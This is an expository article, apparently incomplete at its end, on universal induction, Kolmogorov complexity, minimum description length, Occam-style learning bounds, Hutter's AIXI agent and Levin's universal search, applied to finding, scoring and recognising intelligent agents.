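# Universal induction and the shortest-program prior as a way to identify intelligent agents

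## Background on programs, predictions and agents

Universal induction is a mathematical theory of prediction in which every computer program counts as a hypothesis about where some data came from. Programs whose output disagrees with the data are ruled out, and the shorter programs among the rest get more weight. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff developed the theory in the early 1960s as a general account of how a finite series of observations can support a prediction about the next one. Later researchers have used the same preference for short programs to search for intelligent agents, to grade them, and to decide whether a system with unknown inner workings is an agent.

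### Programs as hypotheses

The exact notion of a program comes from Alan Turing's work of 1936. A Turing machine has a head that moves along an unlimited tape, reads one symbol at a time and follows a finite list of rules about what to write and where to go next. Because the list is finite, it can be written as a string of bits, so all Turing machines can be numbered. A universal machine takes a number i and an input x, and produces whatever the i-th machine would produce from x. A single machine can therefore carry out any computation that any Turing machine can, given the right instructions.

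There are infinitely many universal machines. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, counts Python, Lisp and the computer game Minecraft as universal systems. Measuring a program's length requires choosing one universal machine, called the reference machine, which amounts to choosing a programming language. A program is then a finite string of bits that the reference machine can run.

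A program becomes a hypothesis when someone compares its output with data. Suppose the data so far are 010101. A program that prints 01 forever fits these data and predicts a 0 next, but a program that prints 010101 and then only 1s fits just as well and predicts a 1. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) describes prediction as a problem in which a hidden program produces bits one at a time. The guesser must answer with a program whose output matches every bit seen so far, and the rest of that output is the prediction.

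Many problems fit this format. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), Rathmanner and Hutter recast classification as sequence prediction. The sequence lists each known item followed by its class, then ends with a new item. The next symbol to predict is that item's class.

### Kolmogorov complexity

Rathmanner and Hutter show what description length measures with two numbers of a thousand digits each, one made up entirely of 9s and the other of digits drawn at random. The phrase "One thousand 9s in a row" completely describes the first in about two dozen characters, and a one-line loop prints it. The similarly short phrase "a random thousand-digit number" does not completely describe the second, because it also fits a vast number of others. The shortest program that prints the second number normally has to contain all its digits, which take about 3,300 bits.

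The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes the reference machine U output x:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\, \mathrm{length}(p) : U(p) = x \,\}$$

Most strings are like the random number in that no program much shorter than the string outputs it. There are $2^n$ strings of n bits but at most $2^{n-c} - 1$ programs shorter than n − c bits, and each program outputs at most one string. So fewer than one string in $2^c$ has a program more than c bits shorter than itself. For c = 10, that is fewer than one in a thousand.

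A string can have low complexity without looking regular. Bédard's example is the first ten billion digits of π. Counting how often each digit occurs reveals no pattern that would help compress them, and a code that uses four bits per digit needs forty billion bits, yet a short formula generates them all. K(x) reflects any pattern in x that a program can express, whether or not a person would notice it. This generality also makes the measure harder to use, because no program can compute K(x) for every x. Any program that prints x gives an upper limit on K(x), but it is harder to show that no shorter program would work.

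K(x) depends on the reference machine, but switching machines changes it by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the string. For example, a Lisp program will run on a Python machine if a Lisp interpreter is put in front of it, and vice versa, so the two measures of complexity differ by at most the length of an interpreter. This constant hardly matters for very long strings, but it can be larger than K(x) itself for short ones.

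### Prefix-free programs

Programs are usually required to form a prefix-free set, in which none is the beginning of another. Otherwise, if 10 and 101 were both programs, a machine that reads one bit at a time could not determine, after 10, whether to start work or wait for more. The set {0, 10, 110, 111} is prefix-free, but the ordinary binary numerals are not, because 1 is the beginning of 10. An end marker after each numeral would help, but it would add a symbol that a count of bits leaves out. A program therefore has to contain the information about its own length. One simple method is to put as many 1s in front of a string as the string has bits, then a 0, then the string, so 101 becomes 1110101. This roughly doubles the length, and more efficient methods add far fewer bits.

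Suppose each string of length $l$ gets the weight $2^{-l}$. There are $2^l$ strings of length $l$, so the weights for each length add up to 1. The trouble is that the weights of all strings have an infinite sum and therefore cannot be probabilities. For a prefix-free set, the sum never exceeds 1, a result known as Kraft's inequality. The four strings above give 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. For prefix-free programs, if coin tosses supply the bits that the machine reads, $2^{-l}$ is the chance that the tosses produce a given program of length $l$. K conventionally denotes complexity measured on prefix-free programs.

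### Occam, Epicurus and Bayes

Many programs will fit any finite stretch of data, and two old principles for choosing among them conflict. Occam's razor, named after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, is to prefer the simpler hypothesis. In its strict form, this means keeping only the simplest hypothesis that fits. The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus taught that one should keep every hypothesis that fits.

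Rathmanner and Hutter test Epicurus's advice on a watch that shows one o'clock. The time may be one o'clock, but it may also be three, if the watch is two hours slow, or ten in the morning, if a friend has set the watch forward as a joke. Someone who kept all these explanations and believed them equally could not use a watch to tell the time. However, a strict Occam's razor wrongly turns a preference for the simplest explanation into a certainty.

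Bayes' rule updates the probabilities of hypotheses when data arrive. Each hypothesis starts with a probability, called its prior. The rule multiplies each prior by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The results are called posteriors. For example, an urn might hold either only black balls or equal numbers of black and white, with a prior of 1/2 for each possibility. A black ball is drawn and put back. This draw had probability 1 under the all-black hypothesis and 1/2 under the mixed one, so the products are 1/2 and 1/4, and the posteriors are 2/3 and 1/3. The probability that the next ball is black is then 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2, which is 5/6. Using only the more probable hypothesis would give 1. The posteriors also depend on the priors. If the all-black hypothesis had started at 1/10, the same draw would have raised it only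 to 2/11.

The prior matters even more when programs print definite bits. Such a program gives the observed data a probability of either 1 or 0, so the data rule out some programs and leave the ratios between the probabilities of the rest unchanged. Evidence therefore cannot favour one of two programs that have matched the data so far, even if they predict different next bits. After 010101, for example, only the prior can favour the alternating program over the one that switches to 1s.

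An Occam-style prior gives simpler hypotheses more weight before the data are in. Solomonoff's universal prior, for example, keeps every program that fits the data, as Epicurus advised, and halves a program's weight for each additional bit. The shortest-program rule applies Occam's razor strictly, keeping only the shortest program that fits.

Solomonoff described the idea in a 1960 technical report and a two-part journal paper four years later. He conceded in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964) that the paper contained few rigorous results. According to Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, it drew little attention until the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov began to cite it in 1968. Kolmogorov had independently reached the same measure of complexity and published it in 1965. He wanted a theory of information and randomness, whereas Solomonoff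 wanted a prior and treated complexity as a by-product. Gregory Chaitin was the third to find the measure, in 1966. Leonid Levin gave the universal prior its cleaner modern definition, and in 1973 he published a method of searching through programs based on their running time as well as their length. In the mid-1970s, Levin and Chaitin introduced the prefix-free version of complexity. From 2000 onwards, Marcus Hutter extended the theory from prediction to action with an ideal agent called AIXI.

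### Policies, environments and lookup tables

Unlike a predictor, an agent affects what comes next, so the theory of agents replaces the sequence of bits with a loop. In each round, a policy outputs an action, and an environment returns an observation and, in some models, a reward (a number that measures success). Sunehag and Hutter define a policy as a function from the whole history of actions and perceptions to the next action. A computable environment is a machine that waits for an action, processes it and outputs a perception.

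In noughts and crosses, an action is choosing a square. The environment consists of the rules and the opponent, the observation is the board after the opponent's reply, and the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. In long games or tasks, theorists often discount later rewards by a fixed factor per round. With a factor of 0.9, a reward ten rounds away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

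Under this definition, a policy need not be clever or want anything. The most basic kind is a lookup table, which lists an action for every possible history. Tables grow quickly with the number of rounds. If each round brings one of two observations, a table for twenty rounds needs 1,048,575 entries, even if it omits the histories that the policy's own actions rule out. Some tables can be replaced by a short rule, such as "repeat the last observation as the next action", but by the counting argument above, nearly all cannot be reproduced by a program much shorter than the table itself.

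"Agent" is a narrower term than "policy" and here means a system whose actions one can usefully describe as serving a goal. Whether a given table counts as an agent is one of the things in dispute.

### Three tasks called identification

"Identifying an intelligent agent" can mean finding one among all possible programs. The searcher has a test and runs programs in order of length, shortest first, until one passes. If the test is never to lose at noughts and crosses, a program that looks ahead through every continuation of the game would pass, and so would a program that stores the right reply to every position. The search would reach the look-ahead program first because it orders agents by their own length, and the look-ahead program is shorter.

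Identifying an intelligent agent can also mean scoring a candidate that someone has already supplied. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter characterises intelligence as the ability to do well in a wide range of environments. The formal version averages an agent's success over all computable environments and gives the simple ones more weight. The weights depend on the length of each environment's program, and the agent's own length does not affect its score. A look-ahead program and a stored table that make the same moves in every situation must therefore receive the same score.

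The remaining task is to recognise an agent from its behaviour, with no test and perhaps no knowledge of any reward. An observer has a record of a system's moves and looks for the shortest description of them. "It tries to get three in a row and to stop the other side from doing so" may take far fewer bits than a list of the moves or a description of the mechanism behind them. If describing a goal is shorter in this way, that is a reason to call the system an agent.

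These lengths can differ widely within a single system. The stored table for noughts and crosses is a long program, but the rules of its environment are short and its goal fits in a sentence. A program that picks its squares from the digits of π is very short but plays the same game badly, and no goal describes its moves more briefly than the program itself does. A short agent program therefore does not guarantee a high score or a purpose that anyone could state.

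## How an ordering by length becomes a prior, and what that prior guarantees

Sorting programs by length ranks them but does not determine how much more a shorter program should count. A prior does this by giving every program a weight, and the weights must add up to no more than 1. Solomonoff gave a program of l bits the weight $2^{-l}$, so a 10-bit program counts four times as much as a 12-bit one.

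### Kraft's inequality

Kraft's inequality, which keeps the weights of a prefix-free set from adding up to more than 1, has a short proof by coin tosses. An endless series of tosses cannot begin with two programs from the set, because the shorter program would then be the beginning of the longer one. The events exclude one another, so their chances, which are the weights $2^{-l}$, add up to at most 1:

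$$\sum_p 2^{-l(p)} \le 1$$

Weights can also be converted back into lengths. For any weights that add up to at most 1, there is a prefix-free code that gives a hypothesis of weight w a codeword of −log₂ w bits, rounded up, as Poland and Hutter note in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*. A hypothesis with a prior of 1/1,000 gets a codeword of 10 bits. Every prior therefore favours short descriptions in the code built from its own weights, so a preference for short programs restricts the choice of prior only if the reference machine is fixed on other grounds.

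Sunehag and Hutter derive the weight $2^{-l}$ from indifference, meaning that someone who knows nothing should treat 0 and 1 as equally likely at every place in the code. Their example is a closed box that holds an apple, an orange or a carrot. One code first separates vegetables (0) from fruit (1), then splits fruit into apples (10) and oranges (11). Indifference about each bit gives the carrot a probability of 1/2 and each fruit 1/4. Another code uses a three-letter alphabet with one letter per object, so indifference gives each object a probability of 1/3. The priors differ even though the ignorance is the same. For programs, the reference machine serves as the code, so the prior depends on which machine is chosen.

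### The universal prior

Solomonoff's universal prior adds up the weights of all programs that reproduce the data. Let x be the bits seen so far and U the reference machine. Then

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-l(p)}$$

where U(p) = x* means that U, when it runs p, prints x and possibly more bits after it. The programs in this sum need not halt. If U has already printed x after reading 1011, then 10110 and 10111 would also lead it to print x, and the sum leaves out such extensions. The programs that remain form a prefix-free set, so M(x) cannot exceed 1. M(x) is also the chance that U prints something beginning with x when coin tosses supply its input.

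The predicted probability that the next symbol is a is the share of the weight that belongs to programs which print a next:

$$M(a \mid x) = \frac{M(xa)}{M(x)}$$

This is Bayes' rule applied to programs, with the division as the rescaling step.

M(x0) and M(x1) can add up to less than M(x), because some programs print x and then run forever without printing more. A function that can lose probability in this way is called a semimeasure. Some researchers have interpreted the lost probability as the chance that the world ends. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, finds this hard to reconcile with the claim that binary prediction covers every problem, since the end of the world could be encoded in the sequence itself. He regards semimeasures as mainly a formal device, used because no program can determine in advance which programs will get stuck in this way.

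### Every prior has favourites

One argument makes a preference for short programs look almost unavoidable. Infinitely many hypotheses cannot all have the same positive probability, because the sum would be infinite. At most 100 hypotheses can have a prior of 1% or more, and in general, as Poland and Hutter (2005) point out in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, only finitely many can lie above any given positive level. The weights must therefore approach zero when the hypotheses are listed from most to least probable. Length also has a special role, because there are $2^l$ strings of $l$ bits, so their average weight is at most $2^{-l}$ under any prior.

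These results give no reason to order hypotheses by length. If we list the programs in order of length, move one million-bit program to the front, and give the n-th program on the new list the weight $2^{-n}$, we get a legitimate prior that declines along its list but puts half of all belief on a million-bit program. The limit on the average weight allows this, because one heavy string among $2^{1,000,000}$ hardly affects the average. A prior could also start to decline with length only beyond any length that anyone will ever examine. The argument proves that every prior gives some programs more weight than others, but it does not show that the favoured programs should be short.

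### One program or all of them

Someone who accepts the weights $2^{-l}$ still has to choose between predicting with all the programs that fit the data and predicting with only the shortest. The two can give opposite predictions. Suppose four programs fit the data. One has 4 bits and predicts a 0, and the other three have 5 bits each and predict a 1. The shortest-program rule predicts 0. In the mixture of all four, the 4-bit program has weight 1/16, or 2/32, and the other three have a total weight of 3/32, so the mixture gives 1 a probability of 3/5.

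The disagreement is easy to overlook because the two methods assign similar values to whole strings. In the example, the best program for x followed by 1 has 5 bits, and all three programs together have the weight of a single program of about 3.4 bits. Keeping only the best one therefore changes the value by less than two bits. But a prediction depends on the ratio between two such values, and a difference of that size can reverse it. For this reason, Hutter (2005), in *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, studied prediction from the single shortest program. This method converges to the right answer if the data come from a deterministic program, but if the data contain noise, it can fail with positive probability, whereas the mixture does not. Hutter did not suggest that the method fails on sequences that occur in practice.

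For hypotheses that give probabilities, the usual counterpart of the shortest-program rule is the principle of minimum description length (MDL), which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen formulated under Solomonoff's influence. In the idealised version that Vitányi and Li define in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, one picks the hypothesis H that minimises

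$$K(H) + K(D \mid H)$$

where K(D | H) is the number of bits needed to describe the data D with the help of H. Say a coin has come up heads 900 times in 1,000 tosses. The hypothesis of a fair coin takes almost no bits to state, but leaves 1,000 bits for the results. A coin that favours heads nine to one leaves about 469 bits for the results, and stating the bias might take another 20. A list of every toss leaves nothing to describe, but the plain list is itself 1,000 bits long. MDL picks the biased coin. For a program that prints the data exactly, K(D | H) is practically zero and MDL reduces to the shortest-program rule.

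As with the urn of black and white balls, the most probable hypothesis need not give the best prediction. In a coin example from Vitányi and Li, the more probable hypothesis gives heads a chance of 1/3, while the average over both hypotheses gives 4/9. The difference can change a decision, since a bet that pays back 2.50 for every 1 staked on heads is worth taking if the chance of heads is 4/9 but not if it is 1/3.

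People usually use the single-hypothesis method because it takes less computation. Poland and Hutter observe that ordinary machine learning mostly works this way. Someone who trains a neural network with a complexity penalty and then makes every prediction with that one network is doing an approximate MDL search.

### The error bound from dominance

The case for the mixture rests on an inequality. Suppose that the data come from a source that gives each string x the probability μ(x), and that some program can compute these probabilities. Let K(μ) be the length of the shortest such program. Then, up to a constant factor that depends on the reference machine,

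$$M(x) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x)$$

for every x. The coin-toss picture explains this too. With probability $2^{-K(\mu)}$, the tosses begin by spelling out the program for μ. The machine can then use the remaining tosses as a source of chance to imitate μ, and it prints x with probability μ(x). The term for this relation is dominance: M can be smaller than μ, but never by more than a fixed factor, however long the data become.

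The error bound follows in three steps.

1. Take logarithms. The ratio μ(x)/M(x) is at most $2^{K(\mu)}$, so its natural logarithm is at most K(μ) ln 2.
2. Split the logarithm into one term for each bit of x, since the probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its successive bits. The average of each term, over data from μ, is the relative entropy between the true probability of the next bit and the predicted one. Relative entropy is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.
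3. For a single bit, the relative entropy is at least twice the squared difference between the two probabilities.

Together these give Solomonoff's bound, here in the form in which Hutter (2007) states it in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, again leaving out a constant that depends on the machine:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}\big[(M(0\mid x_{<t}) - \mu(0\mid x_{<t}))^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

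Here $x_{<t}$ stands for the bits before step t, and E for the average over data from μ. For a source of 1,000 bits, the total over all time is at most about 347. Each prediction that is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to this total, so an infinite sequence contains at most about 34,700 such predictions on average.

The bound limits how many bad predictions there are but not when they occur. A source can behave like a much simpler one for a billion steps before it changes. It is also generally impossible to calculate how many bad predictions remain, because K(μ) is uncomputable.

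Someone who has to act on the predictions will care about losses more than squared differences. Hutter gives a bound for these as well. Let L be the expected number of errors that a forecaster who knew μ would make. A forecaster who uses M makes at most

$$2K(\mu)\ln 2 + 2\sqrt{L\,K(\mu)\ln 2}$$

more, again up to a constant. Take a 1,000-bit source so noisy that even the informed forecaster gets one bit in ten wrong. Over 100,000 bits, the informed forecaster makes 10,000 errors and M may add up to about 6,700. Over ten million bits the figures are a million and about 54,000, so the relative cost of ignorance has dropped from 67% to about 5%.

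Another version of the guarantee requires no assumption about where the data come from. A forecast's loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that came, so a forecast of 1/2 has a loss of one bit. Sterkenburg shows that on every sequence, the total loss of a mixture exceeds that of any predictor in it by at most −log₂ w bits, where w is that predictor's weight. If a predictor has a weight of $2^{-1000}$, the mixture's total loss is therefore never more than 1,000 bits above that predictor's. The bound is only relative, so if every predictor in the mixture does badly, the mixture may too.

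Simplicity plays a small part in these proofs. The same three steps work with any positive weight w in place of $2^{-K(\mu)}$, and give a total error of at most ½ ln(1/w). For example, we could give one particular million-bit program a weight of 1/2 and halve all the other weights. The bound would then be about 0.35 if that program is the true source, and the bound for any other source would rise by the same 0.35. Sterkenburg concludes that dominance makes the universal prior reliable and that it is unclear what Occam's razor adds. He also points out that the same class of priors has other mathematical descriptions, in which program lengths do not appear in this way.

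Length still has a real advantage for someone with no special knowledge, because no other computable weighting can do much better. By a standard inequality that Hutter lists, K(μ) is at most −log₂ w(μ) plus the number of bits needed to describe the weighting w, up to a constant. The fan's prior is no exception, because describing it includes describing the favourite program, which takes about a million bits for most million-bit programs. These description lengths, too, are measured on the chosen reference machine.

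### The price of keeping only the shortest program

When the data come from a deterministic program of l bits, the mixture and the shortest-program rule can be compared by counting mistakes. Suppose a forecaster always predicts the bit that has more weight behind it. Each mistake eliminates the programs that predicted the wrong bit, which held at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below $2^{-l}$, because the true program is never eliminated. The forecaster therefore makes at most l mistakes.

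Under the shortest-program rule, each mistake is guaranteed to eliminate only the program that made it. *Universal probability-free prediction* (Vovk and Pavlovic, 2016) uses the same kind of count for a list of N candidate laws of nature. Every mistake refutes at least one law, so there are at most N mistakes. By Kraft's inequality, a prefix-free set has at most $2^l$ programs of l bits or fewer. If the true program is l bits long, the shortest-program rule can therefore make up to $2^l − 1$ mistakes before it settles on that program. For l = 20, the limits are 20 mistakes for the weighted majority and 1,048,575 for the shortest-program rule.

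Poland and Hutter proved the corresponding result for MDL. If the true hypothesis has weight $w$, the total squared error, counted over both possible values of each bit, is at most $\ln(1/w)$ for the mixture and $1/w + \ln(1/w)$ for MDL. When $w = 2^{-10}$, the bound is about 7 for the mixture and 1,031 for MDL.

They also showed that the larger bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. Their example has N equally weighted hypotheses. The true one is an endless run of 1s, and each of the others switches from 1s to 0s for good at a different step, from step 1 to step N − 1. At each of these steps, one surviving hypothesis predicts a 0 and the others predict a 1. Their version of MDL compares only the best hypothesis for each possible next bit, and these tie, so it gives both bits a probability of 1/2. With N = 1,024, this happens 1,023 times in a row. A forecaster who breaks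 each tie in favour of the hypothesis that is about to switch would be wrong all 1,023 times. The weighted majority predicts a 1 from the start and can go wrong only at the last switch, when two hypotheses are left.

This example depends heavily on the equal weights. On an ordinary reference machine, "print 1 forever" is among the shortest programs, while a program that switches at step 617 is longer because it has to contain the number 617. The shortest-program rule would therefore get this sequence right almost at once. The example shows what can happen when several hypotheses of similar length agree on the past and later diverge one after another. The theorem does not establish how often real problems look like that.

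MDL performs better on independent data. In *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* (2004), Poland and Hutter considered a fair coin and many rival hypotheses with biases ever closer to 1/2. If every hypothesis has a 20-bit description, MDL's total squared error is at least about 12,500, while the mixture's is at most 14. But MDL's expected error after n tosses shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, and most of the total builds up extremely late, so a user would hardly notice it. In the run of 1s, by contrast, the errors are large and come at the beginning.

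### How many tests a short program needs

Solomonoff's bound applies to a forecaster who keeps learning from a single endless sequence. A person searching for an agent instead runs a finite number of tests, finds a program that passes them all, and wants to know how it will do afterwards. A theorem in *Occam's razor* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1987) covers this case.

Consider a single program that would fail more than a fraction ε of all possible tests. The chance that it passes n independent tests is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is less than $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. There are at most $2^l$ programs of up to l bits, so the chance that any bad program among them passes is at most $2^l e^{-\varepsilon n}$. This is no more than δ if

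$$n \ge \frac{l\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

With that many tests, we can be confident at level 1 − δ that no program of up to l bits that passes them all has a failure rate above ε. For ε = δ = 0.01, a 1,000-bit program needs about 70,000 tests, and a one-megabyte agent (eight million bits) needs about 555 million. Almost all of these tests are needed because of the program's length. Raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9999% would add only about 900.

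Someone who tries programs in order of length does not know in advance how long the program that passes will be. If each program of length $l$ gets a share of the risk equal to $\delta\,2^{-l}$, then by Kraft's inequality the shares add up to at most $\delta$. The formula therefore holds for all lengths at once, with $l$ as the length of whichever program passes.

The formula also shows why a stored list of answers should not be trusted. A table that uses one bit for each of n tests has l = n, and the formula then allows a failure rate of more than 69%, worse than guessing at yes-or-no questions. The chosen hypothesis must be considerably shorter than the record of the tests it passed, but it does not have to be the shortest possible. The original theorem, in *Occam's razor*, requires only a fast method that finds a nearly minimal hypothesis consistent with the observations. Any such method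 is a successful learner in the sense of the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, which means that it will probably find an approximately correct answer in a reasonable time. According to Keinath-Esmail (2023), in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*, Board and Pitt proved a partial converse in 1990. They showed that if a class of concepts is learnable in this sense and can absorb lists of exceptions, then some method of this Occam type learns it. Their method produced hypotheses whose complexity depended on δ, and Keinath-Esmail removed that dependence.

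The assumptions are strict. The tests must be independent draws from the same distribution as the cases the program will later handle. Each test must have a definite result, the winner must pass every test, and the code that defines length must be fixed before anyone sees the tests. If the winner may fail some tests, a standard inequality replaces ε in the denominator with $2\varepsilon^2$, where ε is now the gap between the observed and the true failure rate. The 1,000-bit program then needs about 3.5 million tests. For an agent, a test is usually a whole episode, such as a complete game, because the moves within a game depend on one another. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, remark that the original papers and the textbooks could easily give the impression that the theorem justifies Occam's razor, at least for independent samples without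 noise.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi disputes that this guarantee depends on programs being short. The proof uses only the number of candidates, and short programs matter because there are few of them. In *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), Shalizi numbers all possible rules and admits only those whose number is $m^{m^m}$, where m is a prime no larger than the number of tests. With 1,000 tests, there are 168 such primes. The chance that any of the 168 rules has a failure rate of 1% or more and still passes every test is below 0.8%. Yet most of these rules are enormous. Even for m = 7, the rule's number has more than two million bits.

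The example is slightly flawed, because "the rule whose number is $7^{7^7}$" is itself a short description. A short program could compute the number and then run the rule, so these rules have low Kolmogorov complexity. To fix this, suppose someone tosses coins to produce 168 strings of a million bits each, and declares them the only candidates before any test takes place. Almost certainly none of them has a description much shorter than itself, yet the guarantee is exactly the same.

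The bound therefore gives a stronger guarantee for any small set of candidates fixed in advance, whatever the set contains. It does not guarantee that the set contains a program that passes, and a set of 168 random strings almost certainly would not. Defending short programs requires a further claim about the world, that problems worth solving tend to have short solutions. The theorem neither uses nor supports this claim. The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett goes further and denies that length is the right property to select for.

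### AIXI

The guarantees so far concern forecasts that do not affect the data. Hutter's AIXI is what results when an agent uses the universal prior to choose its actions. In round k it takes the action

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-l(q)}$$

where a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

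- **The last sum** is the universal prior with actions added. Each q is a program for an environment, and l(q) is its length. The sum covers all programs that would answer the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$ with exactly these observations and rewards. The first k − 1 rounds have already happened, so any program that contradicts the history drops out.
- **The bracket** is the total reward from the present round to round m, the last one that the agent takes into account. The name for this limit is the horizon.
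- **The sums over o and r** average that total over everything the environment might return, with the weights from the last sum. The weights do not add up to 1, but rescaling them would multiply every option by the same factor and leave the choice unchanged.
- **The maxima** stand for the agent's later choices. They alternate with the sums because the agent will pick each later action after it has seen the results of the earlier ones.
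- **The arg max** at the front selects the present action with the highest average.

The alternation lets AIXI explore when information is useful for later choices, without a separate instruction to be curious. In a small example, AIXI has two levers, and two environment programs fit its history. Under the 3-bit program, lever A gives a reward of 4 and lever B gives nothing. Under the 4-bit program, A also gives 4 but B gives 10. The programs' weights are 1/8 and 1/16, so their probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. With one round left, the expected reward is 4 for A and about 3.3 for B, so AIXI pulls A. With two rounds left, pulling A twice gives 8. Pulling B first reveals which program is right. If it is the 3-bit program, AIXI switches to A and gets a total of 4. If it is the 4-bit program, AIXI pulls B again and gets 20. The expected total is about 9.3, so AIXI starts with B.

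An agent that followed the shortest-program rule would assume that B yields nothing and pull A forever. Since A yields 4 under both programs, the agent would never see evidence against its assumption. A forecaster that relies on the shortest program at least finds out when it is wrong, even if that takes $2^l$ mistakes, but an agent may never find out because its own actions determine which data it gets.

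Even with the full mixture, the error bound for forecasts does not carry over to actions. AIXI's predictions still converge to the truth along the history it encounters, but they may remain wrong about actions it never takes. A single action can also do permanent damage. For example, an agent might face two doors that lock behind whoever goes through them. In one environment, the left door leads to a reward in every later round and the right door to none, while in another environment the reverse is true. A forecaster that got this wrong would make one mistake, but an agent that chooses the wrong door loses every later reward, and no policy chooses correctly in both environments.

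Hutter therefore concedes that no agent of this kind can have a bound like the one for prediction. He proves a weaker property, Pareto optimality, which means that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), which Hutter supervised, Legg adds that rapid convergence to the best behaviour is provably impossible in some settings and was still an open question in others.

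AIXI is uncomputable, like the prior it uses. Its formula also places the agent outside the world it models. Each program q describes an environment that receives actions, but no program describes how the agent chooses them. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) instead give agents a universal prior over whole universes that contain the agent, and the agents predict their own actions along with everything else. An agent's actions then count as evidence about others that resemble it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Two identical copies playing this game can each expect the other to make the same choice, and so cooperate.

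## Searching for an agent by running programs in order of length

AIXI computes each action from scratch by considering all possible environments. A more direct approach is to run candidate agents in order of length until one passes a test. This search fits in a few lines of code, but it must handle programs that never stop and a very large number of candidates.

### Programs that never stop

Some very short programs loop forever. If the fifth program on the list only jumps back to its own first instruction, a searcher who waits for each program to finish will never reach the sixth. No general method can tell which programs will stop, so the searcher cannot remove all the looping ones beforehand. A fixed time limit lets the search continue, but it may also cut off a slow program that would have passed the test.

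Taking turns works better. In round one, the first program runs for one step. In round two, the first two programs each run for one more step, and so on. Every program eventually gets as many steps as it needs, and a program that loops forever uses up only its own turns. However, giving programs equal turns makes the search slow. A 100-bit program can have about $2^{100}$ others ahead of it, and by the time its first turn comes, the search has used about $2^{199}$ steps, or $8 \times 10^{59}$.

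Levin's universal search gives out unequal turns. A program of l bits gets a fraction $2^{-l}$ of the running time. By Kraft's inequality these fractions add up to at most 1, so one computer can serve all programs at once. If program p needs t(p) steps to run and to pass the test, the search finds it after at most

$$2^{l(p)} \cdot t(p)$$

steps, as Hutter (2002) explains in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*. An endless loop of 10 bits uses up a thousandth of the time and does no other harm.

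Keeping every unfinished program in memory is impractical, so most versions restart the programs in each round. They set a time budget T, run each program of length $l$ for at most $T \cdot 2^{-l}$ steps, and double T if nothing passes. *Gigamachine* (2017), an implementation for desktop computers, also skips any program whose share of the budget falls below a minimum, which leaves a finite number in each round. In *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, Solomonoff says this version takes at most twice $2^{l} t$, but adding up the rounds gives a factor of up to four. The last budget can be almost twice what was needed, and the earlier rounds together can take as long as the last.

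Levin's search does not go strictly by length. One more bit doubles the cost of finding a program, and so does doubling its running time, so the search in effect ranks programs by

$$l(p) + \log_2 t(p)$$

A 110-bit program that passes after 500 steps comes up before a 100-bit program that needs a million steps. Applying the shortest-program rule strictly would mean rejecting the 110-bit program and continuing the search.

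### What the search costs

Suppose the agent we want is 100 bits long, about as much information as 13 typed characters, and passes the test in a million steps. The search takes about 1.3 × 10^36 steps. At 10^18 steps a second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers, it would last 40 billion years, about three times the age of the universe. Finding a 60-bit agent at the same speed would take about 13 days.

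The million steps have to cover all the testing of a program. By the bound in the previous section, the searcher needs about 7,400 independent tests to be 99% confident that a 100-bit program fails less than 1% of the time. If each test takes a million steps, the search takes about 300 trillion years instead of 40 billion. The searcher must also be able to reset the test environment for every candidate, which is easy with a simulated game and usually impossible with a factory.

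Computer scientists often disregard constant factors, which can be very misleading here. Hutter describes an even simpler schedule, proposed by Li and Vitányi, in which the first program runs at every second step, the next program at every second remaining step, and so on. The k-th program then runs $2^k$ times slower than it would alone, and k can itself be around $2^{100}$. Levin's search is also one of the programs on the list and gets a fixed share of the steps, so the simpler schedule is slower than Levin's search only by a constant factor, which is 2 to the power of the search program's place on the list.

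*Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) defines the difficulty of a task as the length of the shortest policy with an acceptable average score. A similar trick limits this measure if a policy may have unlimited trials and remember earlier ones. The policy can try out all programs, find the best and use it from then on. It succeeds whenever any finite program does, and it is short, so its length caps the difficulty of every solvable task. A penalty for computing time does not help, because the initial search hardly affects the average over infinitely many trials. The paper therefore suggests a finite number of trials, so that the search does affect the average.

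### A search through proofs

Levin's search multiplies the solution's running time by $2^l$. Hutter's 2002 algorithm replaces most of this slowdown with a one-time addition to the running time, for problems already specified exactly by a program p*, which gives the right answers but may be far too slow. For chess, p* could examine every continuation to the end of the game.

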